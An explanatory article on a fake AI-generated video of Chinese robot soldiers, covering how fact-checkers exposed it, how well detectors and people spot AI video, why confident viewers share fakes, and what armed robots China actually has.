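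The first proposed note on an AI-generated video came after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real footage with a false caption. Raters reached agreement on 36% of the AI videos and 30% of the miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible artifacts make AI videos easier to agree on once someone looks closely. The 36% figure includes cases where raters agreed that a note was unhelpful, so the share of AI videos with a visible correction was lower.

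A delay of 11 hours is long for a viral post. If the altered second video's 680,000 views had been spread evenly over 24 hours, about 320,000 would have come before a note proposed at the median time. The real number could easily be higher, because views tend to come early. ISD, a research organization that studies disinformation and extremism, found that helpful notes took a median of more than 15 hours to appear, and that posts got most of their views in the first hours. Someone who watched the video before a note appeared has little reason to open the post again.

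Informal corrections appear much faster than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of misleading posts that eventually displayed a note had a fact-checking reply before anyone wrote the note. The median post had 15.5 such replies by then. But replies sit below the post, and a person scrolling through a feed sees only the video and its caption. The robot video may well have had accurate replies that most of its viewers never read.

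Correcting one misleading post also seems to do little to prevent the next. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 misleading posts that had a displayed note with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Users who were publicly corrected did not go on to post detectably less misleading content than the others. A small effect could still exist, but an account that received a note for sharing the robot video would probably have been about as likely to share the one with the television logo as if it had received no note.

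The articles by Das and Steinwehr were on news sites, while the copies of the video were elsewhere, so viewers had to suspect the video enough to search for it before they would find the articles. A note on X would not have reached every viewer either, because it does not carry over when someone uploads the same file to LinkedIn.

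## How fact-checkers showed that the video was fake

Das and Steinwehr investigated the video in much the same way. Each started with still frames, looked for other copies online, and then checked the picture for things that could not happen on a real firing range.

### Searching for other copies

A reverse image search finds web pages that contain a given picture or similar ones. To use it on a video, a fact-checker saves a few frames and searches for those. Das ran several frames through Google Lens, a free tool, and the results led to the Bilibili upload and its red disclaimer.

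Steinwehr searched with one still from the video and found the YouTube copy, which had a higher resolution than the one on X. The sharper copy is useful because each re-encoding blurs fine detail, which can hide an artifact or produce something that looks like one. If two cars still look fused in the YouTube copy, compression on X is not a good explanation.

Both fact-checkers also compared the robots in the video with the real G1. Das used footage that Unitree had posted on X in September 2025. Steinwehr used a photograph of a G1 with the company's name on its chest, which provided a reference for judging the lettering in the video.

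The fact-checkers also looked at how Unitree presents its products. Das quoted the company's website, where Unitree describes the G1 as a civilian robot and warns users not to make dangerous modifications. This is weak evidence that the video was fake, since a customer could ignore the warning. Steinwehr found no recent mention of weapons on Unitree's profiles but acknowledged that tests could still be under way.

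### The visible errors

Steinwehr went through the video frame by frame and asked Philipp Cachee, an expert in forensic ballistics, about how the robots used their weapons. Das shared the video with the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU), a partner organization that examines media suspected of being AI-generated. The errors they found appear below, ordered roughly from hardest to easiest to explain if the footage were real.

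| Visible error | Reported by | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| A robot moves through a stack of sandbags without stepping over them | Steinwehr | Ordinary computer graphics |
| The name on the robots' chests disappears repeatedly and only partly resembles "Unitree" | Steinwehr | Glare or compression could hide letters but would rarely turn them into others |
| A robot reloads, and two seconds later the magazine is missing from its rifle | Steinwehr | A hidden cut, or a magazine that fell out |
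| The hand of a person giving a firing order merges with a radio | Steinwehr | Motion blur or compression |
| Two cars in the background are deformed and fused together | Steinwehr | Low resolution, with one car parked behind the other |
| Rifles fire without ejecting shell casings | Cachee, quoted by Steinwehr, and the DAU, cited by Das | Prop weapons, or casings too small and fast for the camera |
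| The Chinese flag on the robots' shoulders is a red patch with faint yellow marks | The DAU, cited by Das | Low resolution |
| A robot loads an empty magazine at 0:23 | Cachee, quoted by Steinwehr | A practice reload without ammunition |

Steinwehr wrote that the errors found in the frame-by-frame analysis could not have arisen in editing. This is convincing for the sandbags and the lettering, but less so for the cars, which are small and in the background, where any camera records little detail.

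Cachee concluded that the video was "almost certainly" AI-generated, and noticed that casings were missing in at least two places. Automatic rifles normally eject casings even when they fire blanks, so a training exercise with blanks would not explain why they are missing. The empty magazine is weaker evidence, because soldiers practice reloading with empty magazines. It matters only if the robot went on to fire, and Cachee, as quoted, does not say whether it did.

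Some of these errors show that the scene wasn't filmed, but not that AI made it. An animator who adds a robot to a scene by hand can also let it slide through sandbags. O'Rourke, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, examined an older fake of this kind, an October 2019 parody of a robot soldier that viewers mistook for real footage. Its makers, Corridor Crew, had filmed a person and used computer graphics to replace the person with a robot. The parody had a disclaimer where it was first posted.

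The unstable lettering points more directly to a video generator. In conventional computer graphics, a name on a robot's chest is a fixed image attached to the surface, so its spelling stays the same however the robot moves. A generator redraws the name as the video progresses, so the spelling can change. Black Dot Research's *Does this video show a parade of armed military robots in China?* found a similar fault in an earlier fake, where banners in the crowd showed gibberish instead of Chinese characters. The robots in that video also changed size relative to the crowd from frame to frame.

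### How strong each kind of evidence is

The best single piece of evidence is the uploader's own statement. The Bilibili user disclosed the use of AI before either fact-check appeared, and people have few reasons to present a real video as fake.

The Bilibili user's statement that the video was AI-generated is not quite conclusive. Steinwehr wrote only that the video had "also been uploaded" to Bilibili, and neither article proves that this upload was the first or that the user made the video. Someone with leaked military footage might also call it AI-generated to get it past Chinese censors. But real footage would not show a robot passing through sandbags. The statement and the visual errors come from different sources, so the conclusion does not depend on either one alone.

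The detectors add less to the evidence. Besides Hive AI, Das cited WasItAI and ImageWhisperer, which marked several scenes as AI-generated. Fact Crescendo, which also used WasItAI, describes it as an image detector, so it probably judges each frame separately and cannot detect a magazine that disappears between frames. Steinwehr reached the same conclusion without citing any detector.

### Which video Rogers meant

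Rogers most likely meant the video on the snowy range, but his phrase "combat lane run" could also describe the video in the ruins, where the robots shoot at targets and jump a fence. Steinwehr found errors in that video too. A target appears out of nowhere at 0:33, and a robot pulls its leg through the solid fence at 0:38.

Rogers didn't mention the four-legged robots or drones, which is more informative, since a speaker who wanted to show how advanced the Chinese machines were would probably have mentioned them. He called the soldiers "completely autonomous", but that doesn't help, because footage alone cannot show whether a robot is acting on its own or under remote control.

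Other fake videos match Rogers's description less well. Fact Crescendo examined a clip of a single robot, but Rogers spoke of soldiers in the plural. Black Dot Research examined footage of robots marching in a parade, not running a course.

Rogers's LinkedIn post would show which video he shared, and very probably which one he had in mind at Oakland University. Heartland Signal had presumably seen the post, but its story does not describe the post's video.

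### How well detectors work in general

The detectors were right about the robot video, but that is one case. Liang, Ma and colleagues tested detectors much more widely in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). Their benchmark, RA-Bench, came out in August 2026 and covers wars, disasters, accidents, political events and other subjects where a fake could do harm.

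The researchers began with 675 public videos, cut them into scenes and had volunteers reject the unsuitable ones. After further checks, 1,830 real clips of 3 to 15 seconds remained. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, described each clip. Nine video generators then received the description and the clip's first frame, and each produced its own version of what happened next. Together they produced 16,056 clips.

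Four of the generators were open-source, and the other five, including Seedance 2.0, were available only through a company's service. Those companies' safety filters blocked some requests, so Seedance 2.0 produced 1,524 clips instead of 1,830. The researchers removed all sound and saved every clip with the same type of compression so that detectors couldn't succeed just by recognizing a file format.

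They tested three families of detector:

- Seven traditional detectors, which give each video a score based on patterns in its frames or motion.
- Ten general-purpose AI models that accept video, such as Gemini and GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task.
- Two systems that developers had trained specifically to identify AI-generated video, Skyra (in two versions) and BusterX++.

Two measures matter here. For detectors that give a score, the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip. For detectors that give a verdict, balanced accuracy is

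$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of fakes caught}+\text{share of real clips passed}}{2}$$

On both measures, 50% is what guessing would achieve.

| Detector | Measure | All nine generators | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traditional detectors, average | AUC | 51.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Balanced accuracy | 63.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Balanced accuracy | 51.8% | 50.6% |
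| Skyra-RL, with timestamps | Balanced accuracy | 69.5% | 74.8% |
| Skyra-RL, without timestamps | Balanced accuracy | 54.9% | 54.5% |
| BusterX++ | Balanced accuracy | 49.9% | 49.7% |

The traditional detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests. On RA-Bench their results were not much different from chance, and the best detector varied by generator. Liang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real clips. At that setting, the seven detectors caught an average of 4.0% of the Seedance 2.0 clips, slightly less than the share of real clips they flagged.

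A single accuracy figure can mislead. BusterX++ correctly labeled about 94% of real clips but caught only about 6% of fakes, because it labeled nearly every clip as real. GPT-5.5 did the same and caught no more than 4.4% of fakes with any of the three prompts the researchers used.

Skyra's result was much better, but it depended heavily on timestamps. The system receives 16 frames from a video, each labeled with the time at which it occurs. Liang and colleagues noticed that Skyra was far more likely to flag clips that ended at exactly 5.00 seconds. In one of the datasets released with Skyra, 53.2% of the generated samples ended at that time, compared with 4.0% of the real ones. When the researchers replaced the times with plain frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's advantage mostly disappeared.

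These results do not apply directly to the robot video. The test did not include WasItAI, ImageWhisperer or Hive AI, and commercial detectors may be better than the academic ones. The generated clips in RA-Bench were also only a few seconds long and started from a real photograph, while the robot video lasts 48 seconds, so a detector has many more frames in which to find a fault. Liang and colleagues call the benchmark a snapshot and say that new generators and detectors could quickly change the results.

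### How well people recognize AI-generated video

Twenty students also judged the RA-Bench clips. They did not know where a clip came from and could answer "real", "uncertain" or "generated". They could replay each clip and look at a sheet of 16 frames. Three of the students judged every clip.

| Source of the clip | Judged real | Uncertain | Judged generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 71.9% | 5.3% | 22.8% |
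| Open-source generators, average | 26.3% | 5.0% | 68.6% |
| Closed-source generators, average | 40.6% | 6.5% | 52.9% |
| Kling | 47.7% | 7.3% | 45.1% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.9% | 7.4% | 40.7% |

Seedance 2.0's clips were the hardest to recognize as AI-generated. Reviewers identified them correctly 40.7% of the time, judged them real 51.9% of the time, and answered "uncertain" 7.4% of the time.

The reviewers also mistook real footage for generated video in 22.8% of cases, so one person's suspicion is limited evidence that a clip is fake. Suppose a clip is equally likely to be real or from Seedance 2.0. If one reviewer calls it generated, the chance that it is fake rises from 50% to about 64% (0.407 ÷ (0.407 + 0.228)). If the reviewer calls it real, the chance falls only to about 43%.

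Individual reviewers recognized between 18.8% and 87.5% of the generated clips. Some of that difference reflects how readily each reviewer called any clip generated, since the share of real clips they accepted as real also varied, from 13.7% to 93.3%.

A video of an armed robot can look AI-generated and still be authentic. In *The Robot Dog Video That Looks Like Science Fiction Is Not AI-Generated*, ahmettulga (2026) examined a 32-second video, supposedly from a Chinese exercise, of four-legged robots with submachine guns on their backs. The post concluded that the video was not AI-generated, though this is one blogger's judgment.

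People and software also tend to fail on the same clips. Liang and colleagues collected 633 generated videos that five reviewers in a row had judged real, 159 of them from Seedance 2.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 34.3% of the 633 as generated, compared with 49.9% of videos from the same mix of generators that had not been selected for fooling people.

### What sharing does to a detector

A detector usually receives a copy that people have already shared. To imitate this, Liang and colleagues degraded 150 real clips and 1,350 generated ones in stages. They compressed each clip twice, halved its width and height, cut it to 8 frames per second and put a small news badge in the corner.

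They then reran the systems with special training, in five configurations, four of which were variants of Skyra.

| Treatment | Average share of fakes caught |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Compressed twice | 29.9% |
| Compressed twice, with a news badge | 14.0% |
| Compressed twice, at half the width and height | 7.9% |
| All four changes together | 1.4% |

The last figure probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sharing. Platforms routinely compress and shrink videos, but a cut to 8 frames per second is unusual and would make the video look jerky. The 29.9% for compression alone is a more realistic estimate for a video that someone has downloaded and reposted once or twice.

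The news badge covered about a tenth of the picture's width and left the rest of the scene unchanged, but it roughly halved the share of fakes that the detectors caught. If other detectors respond the same way, the fake state television logo on the second robot video may have made the video harder for software to flag as well as more convincing to people.

After all four changes, the Skyra variants flagged 1.2% to 2.4% of the fakes, but 2.7% to 16% of the real clips, so a "fake" verdict on a badly degraded copy was no more reliable than a "real" one. Even someone who planned to rely only on a detector would have reason to look for a sharper copy, as Steinwehr did.

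### What a viewer could have checked in a few minutes

The reverse image search was the best option. It takes a screenshot and a free tool, and it led Das to the uploader's disclaimer. Someone who could not read Chinese could have used a phone to translate the red text from a picture. By the time Rogers spoke, a search for a phrase such as "Chinese robot soldiers video" would very likely have turned up a fact-check as well.

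Watching the video again at a slower speed would also have helped. A viewer without training can see a robot pass through sandbags and the name on its chest keep changing. Most people would find it harder to notice the missing casings, but Rogers, who counted himself among soldiers when he talked about the video, was better placed to notice them than the students were.

Checking the account that posted the video is quick but less reliable. In its advice on AI-generated videos of American service members, PolitiFact recommends looking at when an account was created and how much it posts. New accounts that repeatedly post the same kind of clip are suspicious. This check works less well when an established account, or someone the viewer knows, has shared the video in good faith.

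A free online detector would have been the least useful of these checks, particularly on a copy saved from X. Even if it had classified the video as real, the viewer would still have needed to run the image search.

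## Why confident viewers mistake AI video for real footage

People seldom run an image search on a video that looks real to them, so viewers who trust their own judgment are the least likely to catch a fake. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well 973 American adults could tell AI-generated videos from recorded ones. They also asked participants how well they expected to do, how sure they were of each answer and whether they would share each clip. Participants judged 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

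### How the test worked

The researchers generated videos of everyday scenes with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and matched each one with real footage. The videos covered health, the environment and entertainment, and included scenes such as someone making avocado toast and a hurricane filmed through a car windshield. A pilot test with 100 people helped them choose 21 pairs.

In November 2025, each participant watched 18 clips, nine of them AI-generated, and never saw both clips from the same pair. The clips lasted 5 to 9 seconds, had no sound and played in a loop. After each one, participants chose "AI-generated" or "human-made", rated their certainty from 0% to 100%, and rated how likely they would be to share the clip in a chat with family or friends, from 1 to 7.

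A single accuracy figure combines skill with habit, as it did for the detector BusterX++, which called nearly every clip real. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing the hit rate $H$, here the share of AI clips that people called AI, with the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of real clips that they called AI. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1.

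The participants recognized 61.5% of the AI clips and wrongly flagged 36.6% of the real ones, so

$$d'=z(0.615)-z(0.366)\approx 0.29-(-0.34)\approx 0.64$$

Xue and colleagues reported a mean $d'$ of 0.66. They calculated $d'$ for each person and then averaged the results, which gives a slightly different number.

A $d'$ of 0 means a person can't tell real clips from fake ones. At 0.64, a person who saw one of each side by side would pick out the fake about 67% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

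The same two rates also give the criterion, $c=-\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H)+z(F)]$, which measures whether people tend to favor one answer. It is positive when they lean toward "human-made" and negative when they lean toward "AI-generated". Here it was about 0.02, so the participants as a group favored neither answer by much.

### Some fakes are much harder than others

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, got a similar overall result, 60%, from 87 people with no professional background in AI, graphics or video. Each person judged 36 silent clips, half of them AI-generated, and could replay a clip before answering. The AI clips were made with text-to-video, image-to-video or outpainting, which extends real footage beyond its frame.

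The last column below shows $d'$ calculated from the published averages, using the 36% of real clips that people called AI as the false-alarm rate.

| Type of clip | Generator | Judged correctly | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | LTX Video | 79% | 1.16 |
| Outpainting | Wan VACE | 49% | 0.33 |
| Text-to-video | Veo 3 | 43% | 0.18 |
| Real footage | none | 64% | n/a |

People mistook the Veo 3 clips for real footage 57% of the time, nearly as often as they accepted real footage as real. But each technique used a different generator, so people may have scored high on image-to-video only because LTX Video was easier to spot. In RA-Bench, reviewers recognized only 40.7% of the clips that Seedance 2.0 made from a still image.

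The 43% also comes from only six clips, but it may be a better guide to how people judge a viral fake than the 61.5% in the larger study. The designers who worked with Sarfraz and colleagues made several versions of each clip and kept the best, as someone hoping for an audience would. Xue and colleagues kept some videos with small physical errors to vary the difficulty.

Participants in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI, which is slightly less than half of everything they saw. These averages don't support the study's conclusion that viewers had a general bias toward calling videos AI. The bias did appear with natural scenery, where participants called just over half of the real clips AI.

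Scenery was also hard to judge in the larger study, where participants recognized 54% of the AI clips about the environment, compared with 67% of those about health. The snow and mountains in the robot video probably did little to help viewers judge it.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Xue and colleagues measured three kinds of overconfidence, each by subtracting a result from a belief:

- **Overestimation** is expecting a higher score than one gets. Someone who predicts 14 correct answers out of 18 and gets 11 has overestimated by about 17 percentage points.
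- **Overplacement** is ranking oneself too high among other people. Participants said where they would stand among 100 American adults, and the researchers compared the answer with their rank in the sample.
- **Overprecision** is being too certain of a particular judgment. A participant who is 80% certain and wrong scores +80 on that clip. One who is 80% certain and right scores −20.

On average, the participants predicted their scores accurately, expecting 61.9% and getting 62.5%. Their average certainty, 63.7%, was also close to their accuracy. But on average they placed themselves at the 63rd percentile, when the average rank is the 50th by definition, so many people judged their own ability fairly well but underestimated other people's. Part of that gap could be justified if people who take online surveys are better at this than other American adults.

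The averages hide large errors in both directions. The researchers divided the participants into four groups by score:

| Correct answers (of 18) | Actual score | Expected score | Average certainty | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 45% | 59% | 62% | 13 | 59 |
| 10–11 | 59% | 61% | 62% | 40 | 60 |
| 12–13 | 69% | 64% | 65% | 67 | 66 |
| 14–18 | 82% | 64% | 67% | 90 | 67 |

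The weakest group overestimated its performance by 14 points, and the strongest underestimated its performance by 18. Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, a pattern in which the least skilled people overrate themselves the most.

Luck probably explains much of the bottom group's low score, because the test had only 18 clips. If every participant had a 62.5% chance of judging each clip correctly, about 20% of them would still get nine or fewer right, and those people would average 46%. The actual bottom group was a quarter of the sample and averaged 45%. Many people in it may have been about as skilled as everyone else, with nothing wrong with their expectations.

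Even if this objection holds, the predictions were nearly useless. Expected scores rose by only 5 points from the weakest group to the strongest, while actual scores rose by 37. A person's claim to be good at spotting AI video is therefore weak evidence that they are.

### Who was more overconfident

Older participants, heavier users of AI tools and people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident on all three measures, seemingly for different reasons. Older participants scored lower than younger ones but didn't rate themselves correspondingly lower. The other two groups scored better than other participants, but their self-ratings were higher still.

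The literacy result is the largest. Participants one standard deviation above average in AI literacy overestimated their score by about 11 percentage points more than an average participant did. But the literacy questionnaire asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I can tell if I am dealing with an application based on artificial intelligence". Someone who strongly agrees is already claiming to be good at the task, so the link between literacy and high expectations is partly built into the measure.

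Party affiliation mattered less. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, Republicans showed about 5 points more overestimation and about 5 points more overprecision than Democrats, but the difference in overplacement was not statistically significant. Republicans had scored lower while rating themselves about the same. The sample included 260 Republicans and 586 Democrats. The study cannot show that party affiliation, age, AI use or literacy caused any of the differences it found, and Xue and colleagues want other researchers to replicate all of these findings before anyone relies on them.

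These results don't establish that Rogers, a Republican who told students that he was in a company that uses AI, was overconfident. The ten characteristics in the analysis together explained only 14% to 28% of the differences in overconfidence between people, depending on the measure. Nobody has tested how well Rogers recognizes AI video or asked how certain he was about this one.

### Certainty and the decision to share

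Each of the three kinds of overconfidence was linked to a greater willingness to share when the researchers analyzed it separately. When they analyzed all three together, only overprecision still had a clear link. Participants whose overprecision was one standard deviation higher, or about 21 points, rated their willingness to share 0.33 points higher on the seven-point scale. The average rating was 2.44, so most people did not want to share most of the clips.

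Greater overprecision was associated with more willingness to share clips that participants judged human-made and less willingness to share clips they judged AI-generated.

When a participant calls an AI clip human-made, the answer is always wrong, so the overprecision score varies only with the participant's certainty. The finding is therefore largely that people are more willing to share a video when they are surer it is real. That seems reasonable, and it goes wrong only because their certainty is such a poor predictor of whether the video is real.

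In the published estimates, 20 more points of certainty that a clip was human-made was associated with only about 0.14 more points of willingness to share it. The relationship reversed for clips judged AI-generated, which is evidence against the explanation that some people choose high numbers on every scale. But it doesn't show that certainty causes sharing, because a participant who liked a clip might have wanted both to share it and to believe it was human-made.

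The participants also answered a question about the clip's origin each time they rated their willingness to share it, which may have made origin matter more than it does on a phone. They were rating whether they would share it in a private chat, while Rogers reposted the robot video on his public LinkedIn page. Posting publicly can hurt a candidate more if it turns out to be a mistake, but it can also help more if the video is striking.

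Xue and colleagues suggest that overprecision begins with a first impression that feels right, so people don't question it. As this idea would predict, they found that overprecise participants were slightly more inclined to call clips human-made. But this is very weak support, because the three kinds of overconfidence together explained only about 0.5% of the differences in that inclination.

### Whether looking harder helps

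*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) used eye tracking and found that viewers' gaze did not differ between real and AI-generated videos. When viewers were asked to detect AI, they looked around the picture more actively but spent less effort on each point.

Viewers' gaze did differ according to what they believed. They took in more information from the videos they ended up calling real, and put more effort into them, possibly because people stop searching once they find a flaw. If so, a person can study a fake carefully, find nothing and become more convinced that it is real. The eye tracking can't show whether looking longer caused the belief or resulted from it.

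Viewers may also sense that something is wrong without concluding that a video is fake. In an experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), people liked a video less when its sound was out of step with its picture, with the average rating falling from 4.23 to 3.83. But when asked whether the video had been digitally altered, some people in every group said yes, including the group that had watched the unaltered version. Obvious visual changes reduced the uncertainty the most. A vague feeling that footage is odd is therefore a reason to check it, but poor evidence of forgery.

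### Viewers who expect fakes

Participants in these detection tests know that some clips are fake, because the researchers ask them whether each one is real. Rogers saw the robot video without its AI label, probably in a feed where nobody had asked him whether it was real.

Experiments suggest that warnings can make viewers more likely to think a video is fake, depending on the kind of warning. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning greatly increased viewers' ratings of how fake a video was. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a specific warning that the video was a deepfake made people more likely to believe that it was, but a general warning that deepfakes exist had no effect on that belief.

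A detection test falls somewhere between the two, since it makes participants consider whether each clip is fake without telling them which ones are. Ordinary viewers probably catch fewer fakes than the participants did, and probably also mistake fewer real videos for fakes. *Seeing Is Not Believing* describes a study of 100 people in which one group first watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had seen the AI videos doubted the real ones more and were less confident in their judgments.

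The robot video also differs from the test clips in ways that could make it easier or harder to recognize as AI-generated. At 48 seconds, it is about seven times as long as the average clip in the main study, which leaves more time for visible errors such as a disappearing magazine. Armed humanoid robots are also strange enough to make some viewers suspicious. But almost nobody has seen a humanoid robot fire a rifle, so viewers can't compare the video with memory as they can with clips of toast or hurricanes.

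Political videos may be especially hard to identify as AI-generated. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026), a press release about the university's own research, reports that American voters overwhelmingly failed to recognize AI-generated content.

### What a viewer already believes

When the picture gives such weak evidence, a viewer's judgment depends mostly on earlier beliefs. In Xue's study, participants called 63.5% of real clips human-made, but also 38.5% of AI clips. As a rough estimate, the impression that a clip looks real should therefore multiply the odds that it is real by about 1.65 (63.5 ÷ 38.5).

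| Chance the viewer gave the video before looking | Chance after deciding that it looks real |
|---|---|
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 87% |

A viewer who already thought China was training robot soldiers could reasonably start near the bottom row, and would then need little persuading. This is ordinary reasoning, but it leads to a false conclusion when the starting belief is wrong or when someone has made a video to fit it.

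People also interpret evidence to fit what they want to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment that included an authentic clip of Donald Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19. In the experiment, 81% of Republicans believed the clip was real, compared with 58% of Democrats.

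Both groups saw the same picture, so the 23-point gap must come from differences between the groups. Bias may not explain all of it, since some Republicans may have remembered the original remarks. But *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), the academic article on the experiment, reports a similar pattern that memory explains less well. People often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes if the videos showed a leading member of their own party in a scandal.

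*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found much the same in a real war. It examined comments on social media posts from Sudan that contained deepfakes or suspected deepfakes. Many people who rejected a fake did so because they opposed its political message, not because they noticed anything wrong with the footage, so a fake that suited their side might well have fooled them. Comments come only from people who felt strongly enough to write one, so the pattern may be weaker among those who just watched.

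None of this research tested whether people who fear Chinese military technology are quicker to believe footage of it. The idea is plausible for Rogers, who had warned about Chinese technology companies since 2012 and who, in remarks Heartland Signal published, treated the robots as a danger soldiers would have to fight. But some viewers without his history clearly believed the video too, so good animation and a missing label may be enough to convince people.

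### Officials and news outlets that made the same mistake

Several people whose work depends on getting facts right have also taken AI videos for real ones, and their politics varied.

During the US government shutdown in the fall of 2025, Fox News Digital reported complaints from AI-generated videos as real. The videos showed women complaining about losing their SNAP benefits (federal food stamps). One of the invented women said she had seven children with seven different fathers. According to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*, the Fox story also mentioned that a Fox contributor had discussed that woman's comments on YouTube and called the video "insane".

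After other journalists pointed out the mistake, Fox rewrote the story and removed the references to the contributor. Mediaite quotes the new headline, "AI videos of SNAP beneficiaries complaining about cuts go viral". In an editor's note, Fox acknowledged that the earlier version had reported on the videos without saying that they appeared to be AI-generated. The admission was clear but mild, given that the original story had depended on the women being real.

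In August 2025, NewsNation host Chris Cuomo mistook a fake video of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, for real footage. The Daily Beast's *Chris Cuomo Gives AOC Bizarre Non-Apology After Falling for Sydney Sweeney Deepfake* describes the video, in which she appeared to speak on the floor of Congress and denounce a jeans advertisement as "blatant Nazi propaganda". Her language was so crude that other viewers quickly identified the video as AI-generated.

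The AI video of Ocasio-Cortez that Cuomo posted still had its label. Pfefferkorn writes in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* that the label was prominent, and a Guardian report preserved in the AI Incident Database calls the video a clearly marked parody. A label helps only people who read it, and someone who finds a video believable or infuriating may not. Rogers might therefore have been fooled even if the robot video had kept its disclaimer. Cuomo deleted his post but demanded that Ocasio-Cortez disavow words she had never said. He later apologized grudgingly on air.

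In May 2026, Heidi Campbell, a Democratic state senator in Tennessee, shared a fake video of Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida. In the PolitiFact fact-check *Altered video of Byron Donalds arguing for insider trading in Congress*, Tuquero (2026) traced it to a real interview in which Donalds talked about his mother. In the altered version, he appears to say that members of Congress should be allowed to trade on inside information and that he wants a Bentley. Campbell's post later became unavailable, and Tuquero mentions no public correction.

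Chris Nelson, a conservative activist, shared the same video within minutes of its appearance on an account with 21 followers. When PolitiFact told him it was fake, he answered, "It looks real to me and it rings true". He treated the video's appearance and his prior belief as separate evidence, but he may have looked less critically because the words matched what he already thought of Donalds. He and Campbell were in opposite political camps, so sympathy for a party can't explain both posts.

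A video may also keep influencing viewers after a correction. In the three experiments on transparency warnings, people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to admit guilt. The video influenced their view of that person's guilt even when they had received a specific warning in advance, believed it and knew the video was fake. Similarly, someone who learns that the robot video is AI-generated could still feel that Chinese robot soldiers are close at hand. But the experiments concerned accusations against one person, so the effect might be weaker for a general impression of a country's army.

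Trump gave an example of a better response, asking someone who knew, on 16 March 2026, the day before Rogers spoke to the students. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), he said that he had seen footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire and had called a general, who told him that the ship had not been hit. PolitiFact (2026) rated the claim that such footage showed a damaged carrier "Pants on Fire", a harsher rating than "False". The story of the call is Trump's own account, and he may have been wrong about the use of AI, since one of PolitiFact's sources was a fact-check that had traced one clip to an old video game.

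Trump then made the opposite mistake, saying that Iran had used AI to show "kamikaze boats" that did not exist. But Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, of Iranian boats loaded with explosives, according to its report on Al-Monitor (2026). Democrats in Oregon seem to have made a similar mistake that October, when they denounced a video of a local candidate as a deepfake. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) reported that the evidence for their claim then failed to hold up.

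## What armed robots China really has

Rogers feared a weapon that China did not have but was trying to develop. Chinese soldiers had been exercising with armed four-legged robots since at least 2024, and in 2025 China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), began looking for humanoids to buy. Reuters' *From Dance Floor to War*, a September 2026 investigation by Eduardo Baptista, drew on more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other records and found no evidence that any operational PLA unit had an armed humanoid.

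### What the Unitree G1 could do in early 2026

The G1 is much smaller than a soldier. Unitree lists it as 1.32 m tall and about 35 kg, with a battery life of about two hours. The basic model costs $13,500. Each arm can carry about 2 kg, or 3 kg in the developer version, which can also have three-fingered hands. The weight limit varies greatly with the arm's position.

A loaded assault rifle typically weighs 3 to 4 kg, so a G1 could probably hold one in both hands but would have little strength left to aim it. Recoil is also a problem, because a 4-gram bullet fired at 900 m/s has a momentum of 3.6 kg·m/s, enough to push a 35 kg robot backward at about 10 cm per second. An 80 kg soldier would move at less than half that speed. A robot that can land a backflip could probably absorb one such push, but automatic fire delivers around ten a second.

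The backflips at the Spring Festival Gala were real. *Geopolitechs' Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala (2026)* describes how Unitree prepared them. The robots practiced hundreds of millions of times in simulation, and engineers then adjusted the physical machines, sometimes changing a movement's timing by a tenth of a second. For the highest jumps, which reached two to three meters, the robots took off from a custom-built launch platform. A robot's drunken collapse was also scripted.

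People disagreed about whether to call this performance autonomous. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* called it the first fully autonomous martial arts show, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, wrote that the industry had moved on from pre-programmed "puppets". *Beyond the Performance* (2026), by an analyst at the market research firm IDC, more usefully describes robots that moved by themselves through routines humans had largely programmed and choreographed. Each robot kept its balance and used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to locate itself on the stage, but it did not decide what to do next. California Insider also mentions human operators offstage.

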